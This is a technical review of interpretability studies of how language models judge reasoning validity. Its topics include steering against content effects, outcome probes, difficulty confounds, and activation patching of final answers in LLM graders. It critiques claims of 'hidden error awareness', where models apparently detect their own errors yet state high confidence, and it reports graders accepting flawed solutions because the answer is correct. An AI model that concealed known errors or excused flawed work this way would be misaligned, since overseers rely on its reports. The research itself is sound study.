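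The result was different in the last layer of Qwen3-8B that they tested. Removing the directions found there left the model with no correct answers to factual questions when the options were labelled "1" and "2", but didn't affect its answers to the same questions when the options were labelled "A" and "B". Those directions were evidently for output. An experiment on late layers can therefore find a direction that controls validity verdicts perfectly without finding where the model works out validity.

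Even the middle-layer result doesn't completely rule out a direction that represents accepting a claim, because "1" always meant "valid" in the logic task but only meant the first option in the factual task. Another task asked the models to accept or reject a claim, with "1" for true and "2" for false, and both interventions affected it. But that task also required deduction, so its result fits either explanation. Asking the models whether simple factual statements are true would help separate the two explanations. Kean and Boix-Adsera's study also doesn't test whether plausibility affects these directions, because it used arguments about things like pink desks, whose conclusions are neither plausible nor implausible.

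### Steering against content effects

Steering might reduce a model's confusion of validity with plausibility. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the mean activation in the true-or-false task from the mean in the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the content effect (CE) from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%. The model still made nearly as many mistakes, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was plausible.

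Qwen3-14B's CE fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and its reported accuracy rose from 86.54% to 96.70%. The paper's main table also gives 96.70% for this model with a chain of thought, so the figure may be a copying error. In both models, the steering vector contains everything that differs on average between the two tasks, including text length and the wording of the instructions, so its success is consistent with the alignment account but doesn't rule out other explanations.

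In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated about 16,000 syllogisms and built a vector by subtracting the mean activation for wrong verdicts from the mean for correct ones. Llama-3.2-1B did best when the researchers subtracted this vector, with accuracy rising from 58.17% to 73.56%, even though one would expect subtracting it to make a model worse and adding it to improve the model.

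Results from two other models explain how this can happen. Adding the vector generally made these models more accurate on invalid arguments, and subtracting it made them more accurate on valid ones. The vector therefore seems to have shifted the models towards one verdict or the other rather than improved their logic. Such a shift helps a model that was giving the other verdict too often.

Valentino and colleagues also define the content effect differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable. Valentino's measure includes the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A model that called every argument valid would score high on it even if it ignored content, and pushing the model towards answering "invalid" could lower the score.

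In Llama-3.2-3B, no fixed amount of steering helped. The researchers then chose the steering direction separately for each argument. They found the training-set activations most similar to the argument's activation, checked whether most of those came from valid or invalid arguments, and steered the model towards that verdict. Llama's accuracy rose from 77.79% to 92.60%, but the same method made almost no difference to the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B.

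The comparison with stored activations is itself a classifier, and its output determines which verdict the steering favours. The improvement in Llama-3.2-3B shows that the model's activations contain more information about validity than its verdicts reflect. Because the judgement of validity came from the classifier, the improvement doesn't show that steering made the model reason better.

### When validity is decodable but verdicts are near chance

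Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) report a similar gap in *When Decodability Is Not Enough*. Five open-weight models judged premise-claim pairs with close to chance accuracy, although validity could be decoded almost perfectly from their activations.

A probe that read only the model's upcoming verdict couldn't score well here, because verdicts that are right about half the time carry almost no information about validity. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the verdicts' accuracy is therefore evidence against one of the main alternative explanations for a good probe score. The probe might still be detecting only differences in wording between valid and invalid pairs.

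A model can also represent the right answer and still perform at chance because it answers "yes" too readily. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a model's default tendency to answer "yes" from the signal from the individual problem. For problems about whether one thing is in front of or behind another, the default was 1.58 and the signal 0.63. If the two add up, the score for "yes" is 1.58 + 0.63 = 2.21 when "yes" is correct and 1.58 − 0.63 = 0.95 when it isn't. Both scores are above zero, so the model outputs "yes" in both cases and is right only half the time. The scores still differ by 1.26, which a probe could detect.

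Lowering the default by 1.58 would make such a model answer both cases correctly, without giving it any new information about the problem. This may also be why a fixed push can improve accuracy on syllogisms. A model whose verdicts have near-chance accuracy may therefore still distinguish valid from invalid arguments.

### A circuit for completing syllogisms

The experiments described so far concern how models judge an argument. Kim, Valentino and Freitas used activation patching to study how a model completes one in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024). They gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, texts like "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured the logit of "C" minus the logit of "B".

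They then replaced the second "B" with an unrelated letter, which broke the link between the premises, and restored activations from the intact text one component at a time. The components that mattered included several attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. One of these heads lowered the score of the repeated term, "B".

Kim and colleagues infer that the model first tends to repeat the opening premise, "All A are B". Some heads detect that "B" occurs twice, another suppresses "B", and later heads carry the remaining term, "C", to the end of the text. Disabling the heads in this circuit reduced performance, and keeping only those heads active preserved it.

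The circuit was also necessary when the researchers replaced the letters with real words, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." But additional heads, which seem to carry world knowledge, then contributed to the answer. Larger models from other families showed similar suppression, but their heads contributed in more complicated ways. So plausibility may enter through components outside the main circuit. This is compatible with the alignment account if those components write to a direction that also represents validity.

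A model can complete a valid argument correctly without checking whether it is valid. A circuit that suppresses the repeated term and outputs the remaining one should also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with "C", although that conclusion doesn't follow. The study is good evidence of how a model produces one kind of inference, but it provides little evidence of how a grader would recognise an invalid one.

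### Plausible conclusions and correct answers as lures

A plausible conclusion in a syllogism resembles a correct answer in a VAIR solution, because both can make a model accept an argument for reasons unrelated to its steps. The alignment between validity and plausibility therefore suggests how a correct answer could override the representation of flawed reasoning, as Sun and colleagues claim. If the directions for "correct answer" and "valid reasoning" overlap, representing 25 as the right answer to Henry's problem could make the grader more likely to accept the whole solution. The syllogism studies don't measure this overlap, which might again come partly from a shared "yes" direction.

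Only half of the content effect has a counterpart in VAIR. The model is more willing to accept invalid reasoning when the ending looks right, but nothing in VAIR corresponds to the rejection of valid reasoning because the ending looks wrong.

The conclusion of the invalid syllogism about dogs and canines doesn't follow from the premises, so accepting it is a mistake on any reading of "valid", whereas accepting Henry's solution with the missing subtraction is a mistake only on the stricter reading.

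A true conclusion is much weaker evidence of a valid argument than a correct answer in mathematics is of good reasoning. "Some dogs are canines" is true whatever the premises are, and anyone can know this without reading them, whereas it is hard to reach an answer like 25 by accident.

This difference may explain why chains of thought help so much more with syllogisms. When a model works through a syllogism's premises, it checks whether the conclusion follows, so what it learned about dogs in training matters less. But working through Henry's problem gives the answer 25, which makes the flawed solution look right. The VAIR graders all wrote chains of thought and still accepted many flawed solutions, so we can't assume that the reduction seen in syllogisms carries over to grading.

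## Probes for whether the model's own answer is right

A grader that judges a solution by solving the problem itself is only as reliable as its own answer. Many probing studies examine that answer rather than a student's steps. An outcome probe reads a model's activations while the model solves a problem and predicts whether its final answer will be correct. The labels are easy to produce because a program can compare each final answer with the reference without anyone reading the reasoning.

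But the label doesn't depend on the reasoning, so all the sound solutions in VAIR and the 1,001 flawed ones would belong to the same class. A wrong answer can also follow mostly sound work. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a farmer whose 52 cows each produce 5 litres of milk a day. Asked for the weekly total, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out 260 litres a day and then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. The outcome label applies to the whole trace (the text of one attempt), so the sound first step is labelled wrong too.

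### Error signals and stated confidence

Yuan and colleagues had nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters attempt 100 competition problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. They trained a logistic probe on each model's activations at the last token of its solution. The cross-validated AUROC was above 0.9 for five of the models and ranged from 0.669 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B.

On 200 new problems, using Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.953 at detecting errors, compared with 0.823 for checking whether five sampled solutions agreed. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 scored only 0.674, because the model gave high ratings to nearly everything, averaging 4.87 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

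The probe had an AUROC of 0.787 even when it used only the activations from the first step of the solution, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used weighted word counts from the text of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors but conceal them, and call this "hidden error awareness". They describe the signal as diagnostic rather than causal because their interventions did little to improve the models' answers.

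Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. For Qwen2.5-3B, the full-trace AUROC is 0.953 in one table and 0.800 in another, which covers only 89 traces. The paper uses the lower figure when it reports that the first step captures 98% of full-trace performance (0.787 / 0.800). Using the higher figure and counting only improvement over chance (0.5), the first step captures 63% (0.287 / 0.453). The 95% confidence interval for the first-step AUROC is also wide, from 0.634 to 0.840. The paper gives the sample size for this AUROC as 89 in one place and 200 in another, so it's unclear whether the probe and the word-count classifier were tested on the same traces.

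The cow example casts doubt on the word "hidden". The probe gave that trace an error score of 0.932, and the model rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. Anyone who knows that a week has seven days can see the error in the text, although Yuan and colleagues write that no surface cue distinguishes the trace from a correct one. A word-count classifier can't detect the error because the number 30 is not unusual.

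The full-trace scores may also partly reflect unfinished solutions. Yuan and colleagues list a limit of 512 new tokens for chains of thought, and 1,024 for "full" ones. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems, fewer than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so many of its solutions may have reached the limit. A solution that stops mid-sentence has no answer and counts as wrong, and a probe at its last token could easily detect that it is incomplete. The paper doesn't report how many solutions the limit cut off.

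Token limits can greatly affect which answers are labeled correct. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its layers four times for each token. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of its answers to grade-school problems were labeled correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be parsed were correct. Many of the original answers had therefore been labeled wrong because the model ran out of tokens.

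### Problem difficulty

A probe that recognises hard problems can predict success without following the reasoning. Suppose a model gets nine out of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one out of ten right on a hard problem. Such a probe gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score.

Pairing each right attempt with each wrong one gives 100 pairs. The probe orders 81 correctly and 1 incorrectly, and it ties on the 18 in which both attempts are at the same problem. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, even though it can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

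Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between problems),

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the score within problems is 0.5 and the score between problems is 81/82. If researchers collect only one attempt per problem, λ is zero. The pooled score then contains no comparison between two attempts at the same problem, however high it is.

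*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) used this design with Qwen3-8B, which made one attempt at each of 1,500 MATH problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the answer would be correct. The best baseline, which combined the model's uncertainty about its next token with the length of the text so far, reached 0.59 after eight tokens.

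However, the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor using only the easy/hard label would have an AUROC of about 0.77. David also scored the probe on each half separately and got 0.77 for the easy problems and 0.72 for the hard ones. The easy/hard split therefore doesn't fully explain the probe's performance, but differences in difficulty within each half still could.

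Bulut reconstructed David's experiment on public data with several attempts per problem. After four tokens, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the original, but the AUROC within problems was 0.496. Bulut also trained a probe to distinguish attempts at the same problem, but the average effect was small, and three problems accounted for most of it. On about 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of problem difficulty that didn't use the solutions' text reached an AUROC of 0.873.

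Bulut also ran a new test on two small models, using a design he fixed in advance. A baseline that used only facts about the problem and the model's identity had an AUROC of 0.83, and adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test neither found a benefit nor ruled out a moderate one.

Probes can predict whether a model will succeed before it has written anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B and probed its activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. Removing the linear effect of prompt length from the activations lowered this to 0.842, and prompt length alone gave 0.657. Di Cicco didn't control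 for the tasks' difficulty tier (easy, medium or hard). The probe can't be detecting the validity of the model's steps, because the model hasn't written any at that point.

To control for problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the mean error score was 0.481 for wrong solutions and 0.278 for right ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The largest difference, for Llama-3.1-8B, corresponds to about 0.69.

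The difference was small for Qwen2.5-14B and reversed for a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions from that model. So in some models the probe detects something about the individual attempt, but far less well than an AUROC of 0.95 suggests. Yuan and colleagues report no such comparison for the first step, where they make their strongest claim about hidden awareness.

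### Stronger text baselines

Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a stronger text-based baseline. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each made 144,000 attempts at about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. The researchers trained a small neural network on the activations to predict whether each attempt ended in the right answer. The baseline was a set of decision trees trained on eleven features of the text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were.

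The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 for the text baseline on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to credit a probe with using information in the activations only if it beat the best baseline by at least 0.05, and this probe did not. Adding its score to the text features still raised their AUROC by about 0.04.

The comparison may understate what the activations contain, because the researchers stored token positions incorrectly and read the activations up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step.

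The choice of text classifier also mattered. A logistic regression on the same eleven features reached only 0.755 and 0.738. Replacing it with decision trees, without adding any information, closed 40% of the gap between the text classifier and the probe for the 4B model and almost half of it for the 8B model.

On a synthetic logic task, Kirin trained a probe to predict whether a solution would succeed from the activations for its first 48 tokens of reasoning. He included only solutions that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. But a language model that he fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens predicted success about as well, so much of the information was evidently available in the text. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong solution to the same question, the probe scored the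 right one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, a result that question difficulty can't explain.

A model computes its activations from the text, so a signal in them can be "hidden" only from a particular method of analyzing that text. In the first-step comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the word-count classifier received only the text of the first step, while the activations also reflected the problem. Some of the gap between 0.787 and 0.590 could therefore come from the problem's difficulty, which the classifier had little information about.

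We can't tell how much of the gap would survive a better baseline by subtracting one study's figures from another's, because the studies tested different things. Subhnil and colleagues analyzed complete traces by newer models on harder problems, and their text features describe habits such as backtracking that a single opening step may not show. Yuan and colleagues may have found a real early signal that a good reader would miss. To show this, they would need to give a strong language model the problem and the first step, and compare its predictions with the probe's on several attempts at the same problem.

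### Three kinds of failure

An outcome probe that detects errors well overall may still miss some kinds. Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong traces into three kinds by running rollouts from various steps of each trace, much as developers do to label steps for process reward models. The invented example below gives the number of successes in eight rollouts from each point.

| Kind of failure | Before step 1 | After step 2 | After step 4 | After step 6 |
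|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Near miss | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Ruined by one step | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

If V(t) is the success rate after step t, the best reachable value is the highest success rate at that step or any later one:

V*(t) = max V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t.

A trace is a capability gap if V* is at most 0.1 from the start. It is ruined if V* starts above 0.1 and later falls to 0.1 or below, and the step where this happens is the fatal step. It is a near miss if V* stays above 0.1 throughout. Taking the maximum prevents one unlucky set of rollouts from deciding the label, so the near miss in the table keeps that label despite its zero after step 2. The researchers tested mostly every second step, so in the last row they would label step 4 as fatal even if step 3 had caused the fall.

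In Subhnil and colleagues' example of a ruined trace, a model finds a sound approach, makes a sign error and then follows the wrong branch. A probe for step validity should be best at catching this kind of failure. But the outcome probe for Qwen3-8B missed 81% of ruined traces, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses, counting a wrong trace as missed if the probe assigned it at least a 50% probability of being right.

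The miss rates are high partly because of where the researchers set the threshold. Only 17% of the 8B model's traces were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will give many wrong traces more than a 50% chance of being right. The threshold doesn't explain the difference between the kinds of failure. After the researchers adjusted for initial success rate, trace length, answer position and problem difficulty, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a ruined trace than a near miss. For the 4B model, the adjusted difference was only 3.7 points, below the 8 points the researchers had set as the smallest meaningful effect.

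The ranking also depends on how researchers train the probe. With a probe trained partly on rollout success rates, the chance that a ruined trace outscored a near miss was 0.40 instead of 0.76. Subhnil and colleagues think this training target produced the reversal. By definition, rollouts from the last tested point of a near miss still succeed fairly often, and those from a ruined trace almost never do, so a probe that learns to predict rollout success should rank near misses higher. Outcome labels don't distinguish the two, because both kinds of trace end in a wrong answer.

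### Locating the fatal step

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to find the fatal step and compared it with a rule that uses only the length of the trace. Fatal steps tend to come late, about 70% to 75% of the way through on average, so the rule always picks the step at the same fraction of the way through. If the fraction is 0.75 and the steps are numbered 0 to 20, it picks step 15.

On 2,289 ruined traces by Qwen3-4B, the rule came within two steps of the fatal step 46.9% of the time. The probe did so 46.3% of the time on average and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave a 2.6-point advantage over the rule under one training setup and no clear advantage under another. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers tested only a probe that predicts rollout success rates, and it did worse than the rule (42.9% against 50.3%).

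The labels may be too noisy for a probe to do much better. They are based on 4 to 16 rollouts at each tested point. When the researchers relabelled 815 of the traces using more rollouts, 84 received a label for a different kind of failure. The activations could therefore contain the location of the fatal step even though these probes didn't recover it.

Finding the fatal step would still not mean finding an invalid one. A valid step can be fatal if it leads to a calculation the model can't finish, and rollouts can succeed despite a missing step, as with the labels for process reward models.

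### Labels closer to the steps

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used labels that change during a trace as the model reaches several intermediate answers. They split each chain of thought where the model began a new attempt, had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the answer in each part was correct, and trained a small probe to predict that judgement. The probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.7 and exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems.

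For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the probe predicted whether the coming answer would be correct with 65% accuracy a tenth of the way through each part of the reasoning, and with 79% accuracy at the end of the part. Probes trained on mathematics did worse on logic puzzles, but so did a probe trained on the puzzles. Stopping the model when the probe was confident in an intermediate answer saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. However, an intermediate answer counts as correct even if the model reaches it without justifying it.

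*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target. The game allows an exact separation of two labels, whether the target is still reachable after a move and whether the player's final answer will be correct. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the player could start with 6 × 75 = 450. The target is still reachable, because 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) = 425, but the player may go on to miss it. The researchers trained a model with only 3 million parameters to play the game, and probes could decode both labels.

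The difference-in-means directions for these two properties were only moderately similar, with a cosine similarity of around 0.5 in the model's attention heads, where they were most similar. Researchers therefore can't assume that a direction for eventual success also tracks whether the current state is promising. Neither property is the same as validity, because every legal move in the game is correct arithmetic, including a move that puts the target out of reach.

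Outcome probes also help narrow down what the VAIR probes could be detecting. Every solution in Groups A and C ends in the right answer, so the static probe can't have separated the two groups by answer correctness alone.

Outcome probes do make one part of the override account more plausible. Information about whether an answer is right seems easy to read from many models' activations, and a grader that solves Henry's problem may well have that information when it compares its own answer with the student's 25. But the outcome studies examined models' own solutions, and they don't show that this information displaces any information about the missing subtraction.

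Researchers could test how closely an outcome probe tracks the validity of reasoning by training it on a model's own solutions and applying it to sound and flawed solutions from VAIR. Equal scores would suggest that the probe responds to the answer alone. If the flawed solutions scored lower despite their correct answers, the probe would also be picking up something about the steps.

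## Swapping the final answer inside the model

Sun and colleagues changed the answer in flawed solutions but left the flaws in place to test whether the right answer itself affects the verdict.

### The experiment and its results

They used solutions from Group B, which are flawed but have correct answers, and which the model accepts. They raised each integer answer N to N + 1 and kept the reasoning the same, so Henry's solution with the missing subtraction would end in "Answer: 26". They then patched the activations at the answer tokens from the altered solution into a run on the original, and let the model write its evaluation and verdict.

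The researchers compared three interventions. Token replacement changes the number in the text without patching. All-layer patching overwrites the answer's activations in every layer. Single-layer patching overwrites them only in the layer where the dynamic probe, which reads the grader's chain of thought, was most accurate. The table shows how often each intervention changed the verdict from "Correct" to "Incorrect".

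| Model | Token replacement | All layers | Single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% (layer 16) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% (layer 15) |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% (layer 19) |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% (layer 72) |

VAIR and IAIR solutions differ in their kinds of error as well as their answers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the answer. Token replacement tests the same flawed solution with two different answers, and the wrong answer reverses at least half of the verdicts in every model.

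Even so, Qwen3-4B accepted about half of the solutions after their final number became wrong. Those acceptances can't depend on the answer line being right, but they may still depend on the right answer, which often appears in the reasoning too. In the solution about Henry, for example, the reasoning already includes the 25 miles he rides between the stops.

Sun and colleagues also report flip rates for each kind of flaw.

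| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 66.7% | 44.4% | too few solutions |
| Missing premises | 47.8% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Missing step | 61.4% | 55.0% | 46.2% |
| Shuffled steps | 52.5% | 48.3% | 44.9% |

The paper describes these as the results of patching "at the intervention layer", which suggests single-layer patching. But a model's overall flip rate is a weighted average of its rates for the individual flaws, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. Only the single-layer rate (44.1%) falls in that range for Qwen3-235B, and only the all-layer rate (55.6%) does for GPT-oss-20B. Qwen3-4B's single-layer rate of 27.6% is also far below its range. The percentages and test statistics for GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B fit all-layer patching of 169 and 293 solutions, respectively. The table therefore seems to mix two interventions, and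 Qwen3-235B's lower figures don't mean that the answer has less influence on that model.

Sun and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the flaws and concluded that the answer is equally necessary for all of them. The samples are too small to support this conclusion, because the tests could easily have missed large differences. If 169 is the right total for GPT-oss-20B, it includes only nine circular solutions and 23 with missing premises. Six of the nine circular solutions flipped, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 88% for the flip rate. The interval for solutions with missing premises is about 29% to 67%.

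### Why patching every layer amounts to editing the text

The flip rates for all-layer patching and token replacement are nearly the same in the Qwen models, and there is a mathematical reason for this. Write h(t, l) for the activation of token t after layer l, and h(t, 0) for the token's initial vector. Since information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, each layer computes

h(t, l + 1) = F(h(1, l), …, h(t, l)),

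where F stands for that layer's calculation. Compare the patched run with a run on the text that really does end in 26.

- Before the answer, the two texts are identical, so the activations are too.
- At the answer, the patch has inserted the activations from the text ending in 26, so these also match.
- After the answer, both texts continue with the same tokens, which start from the same initial vectors. If all the activations match at layer l, then F receives the same inputs in both runs and the activations match at layer l + 1. They therefore match at every layer.

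The two runs give the same scores for the next token. Sun and colleagues had the open-weight models always choose the most probable token, so the models should write the same evaluation word for word in both runs and reach the same verdict.

This holds exactly only if the patch covers every place where the two texts differ, includes the initial vectors, and inserts the same number of tokens as it replaces. Even then, rounding errors can change the course of a long evaluation. The two flip rates are identical for Qwen3-0.6B and differ by at most two points for each of the other Qwen models.

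GPT-oss-20B's two flip rates differ by 14.2 points. If the estimate of 169 solutions is right, token replacement flipped 118 verdicts and all-layer patching flipped 94. Rounding errors should change verdicts about equally in both directions, so they are unlikely to produce a net difference of 24.

Sun and colleagues don't explain this gap. The patch may have started after the first layer, in which case later tokens could attend to the original number once before the patch took effect. An answer that gains a digit, such as 9 becoming 10, may also take up an extra token, misaligning the stored activations with the ones they replace. Comparing the next-token scores in the two runs before the model writes anything would be a quick check. If they differ by more than rounding error, the patch is faulty.

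All-layer patching therefore adds very little to what replacing the tokens in the text had already shown. It confirms that the model's verdict depends on the final number, but it doesn't show where in the model that dependence arises.

### What a reversed verdict shows

A grader should reject a solution to Henry's problem that ends in 26 because that answer is wrong, even if the grader missed the omitted subtraction. Similarly, suppose a proofreader overlooks a missing comma and passes a page, but rejects it after someone misspells the last word. The correct spelling was necessary for the page to pass, but it wasn't why the proofreader missed the comma.

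The same ambiguity affects graders. Three different graders would all give the verdicts that Sun and colleagues observed:

| How the grader works | Ends in 25 | Ends in 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the answer with its own and ignores the steps | Correct | Incorrect |
| Notices the flaw but excuses it when the answer is right | Correct | Incorrect |
| Checks the steps and the answer, but misses the flaw | Correct | Incorrect |

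The term "answer confirmation bias" fits graders that ignore or excuse a flaw in the reasoning because the final answer is right. A grader that misses the flaw does not have this bias, but swapping the answer flips its verdict just as reliably.

Sun and colleagues publish two examples of how GPT-oss-20B's evaluations changed after patching. In one, a student has to simplify 7a³(3a² − a) − 8a(2a − 4) and supports the right answer with empty phrases such as "Axiom of Distributional Necessity". The model first rated the explanation as verbose but essentially correct. After the patch changed the leading term from 21a⁵ to 22a⁵, the model worked out the expression, identified the wrong coefficient and rejected the solution. The coefficient is the only flaw listed in the published part of the evaluation. The verdict changed because the model found the new error, and nothing suggests that it had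 started to count the circular reasoning as a flaw.

In the other example, firefighters have raised $2,100 of their $6,300 goal after three hours. The student asserts that the answer is nine hours without calculating an hourly rate. GPT-oss-20B flagged the missing calculation but accepted the solution because the answer was correct. When the patch changed 9 to 10, the model again criticised the explanation but still accepted the solution on the grounds that the answer was correct, although 10 is wrong.

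This failure to flip is better evidence of answer confirmation bias than the successful flip, because the model's output mentions the weakness and gives the answer as the reason for ignoring it. But it is only one example, and the written reason may not be what produced the verdict.

Across all the patched evaluations, Claude Haiku's labels shifted from blind endorsement and forced rationalization towards strict rejection, while the mix of workflows stayed similar. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the correct answer causes the rationalizing. But Group B contains only accepted solutions, so strict rejection had to start near zero, and an evaluation that ends in "Incorrect" will nearly always receive that label. The polynomial example received it too, although the definition requires the grader to spot the flaw. The shift in labels therefore mostly reflects the flip rate. The share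 of new rejections that mention the original flaw would be a more useful measure.

Without patching, the dynamic probe's output for Group B rises during the evaluation, but with all-layer patching it starts fairly high and then falls quickly towards Group C's. Sun and colleagues conclude that the correct answer causes the model to represent the reasoning as valid.

However, the reasoning is equally flawed in both runs, so a probe that detected only the validity of the steps should classify it as invalid both times. Since the probe's output changes with the answer, either the answer changes how the model represents the steps, as the researchers believe, or the probe partly detects whether the answer is correct or what verdict the model is about to give. A probe that detected only the verdict would show the same fall in output, because most of the patched evaluations end in "Incorrect".

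Splitting the patched solutions by verdict would help show what the probe tracks. By the estimate above, 75 of GPT-oss-20B's 169 patched solutions kept their "Correct" verdict. If the curve for these solutions still rises, the probe is tracking the verdict. If it falls like the curve for the others, the probe is responding to the wrong answer even when the verdict stays "Correct".

The high starting point suggests that the wrong number had little effect on the probe early in the evaluation, and that the model had to do some work before finding the error. Once the model has written that the coefficient should be 21, it can use that part of the chain of thought when processing later tokens. Much of the answer's influence may therefore pass through the text of the evaluation.

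Sun and colleagues anticipate one objection by claiming that a correct answer is causally necessary for the grading failure but not sufficient. It can't be sufficient, since models rarely accept circular solutions even when the answer is correct. They argue that it is necessary because models are much less likely to fail when the correct answer is removed.

This reply addresses the variation between flaws, but it doesn't rule out an unbiased grader that missed the flaw, since such a grader would also require a correct answer for acceptance. "Necessary" is too strong even as a claim about the final number, because between 12.7% and 49.5% of the verdicts stayed at "Correct" after token replacement. The results support the weaker claim that the final number often determines whether the model accepts a solution.

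### How models check a number

If the line before "Answer: 26" still gives 25 miles as the distance Henry rides between the stops, a grader can detect the contradiction by comparing the two numbers, without solving the problem.

Small models seem to check arithmetic in roughly this way. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models read short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and completed a statement about whether the solution was valid. To create errors, the researchers changed one or both of the 13s to another number from 10 to 19. A model got credit only if it judged both the faulty text and its error-free version correctly.

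When only one number was wrong, the four models got between about 60% and 99% of the pairs right. When both places had the same wrong number, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the best model, Phi-3-Mini, got 41% right. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was nearly perfect with a single error, got 3.4%. Yet all four models always produced the right sum when completing the equation themselves.

To find the parts of the models responsible, the researchers used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch without running it. If m is the difference between the logits of "valid" and "invalid", and z is the signal passing from one component to another, then the estimated effect of replacing z with z′ is

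(z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z.

The derivative shows how strongly the output responds to small changes in the signal. One backward pass computes it for every connection in the model, without a separate patched run for each. The estimate can be poor for large changes, so the researchers checked their selection by keeping only the chosen connections. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections reproduced the models' logit differences almost fully.

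Most of these connections were in the middle layers at the position of the final number. They involved attention heads that responded strongly when the digits of the two numbers matched, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. They took the attention patterns of six such heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B from a text with one wrong number and inserted them into a run with a repeated error. The model then detected far more of the repeated errors. However, they multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1, so the experiment shows that these heads can control the verdict when amplified, but not that they control it in normal use.

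The models may fail to use the sum they can calculate because they calculate it too late. Linear probes could generally decode the correct sum only in the higher layers, after the middle layers had compared the numbers. Phi-3-Mini was the exception, with substantial probe accuracy in the middle layers, and it was also the best at detecting repeated errors. That fits the explanation, although four models are too few to establish a pattern.

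The researchers then moved the information to where the model could use it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they took the activation at the first digit of the result in layer 22 and added it to the activation at the second digit in layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. If the researchers made the same addition in the error-free texts, the model can't have achieved this by calling everything invalid, because it had to accept those texts to be counted correct.

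These models answered immediately, whereas the VAIR graders wrote a chain of thought. When a grader writes "40 − 15 = 25", a result from its higher layers becomes a token that its lower layers can process, so the written calculation may have the same effect as the researchers' transfer. In the polynomial example, GPT-oss-20B wrote out the correct expression before it identified the wrong coefficient.

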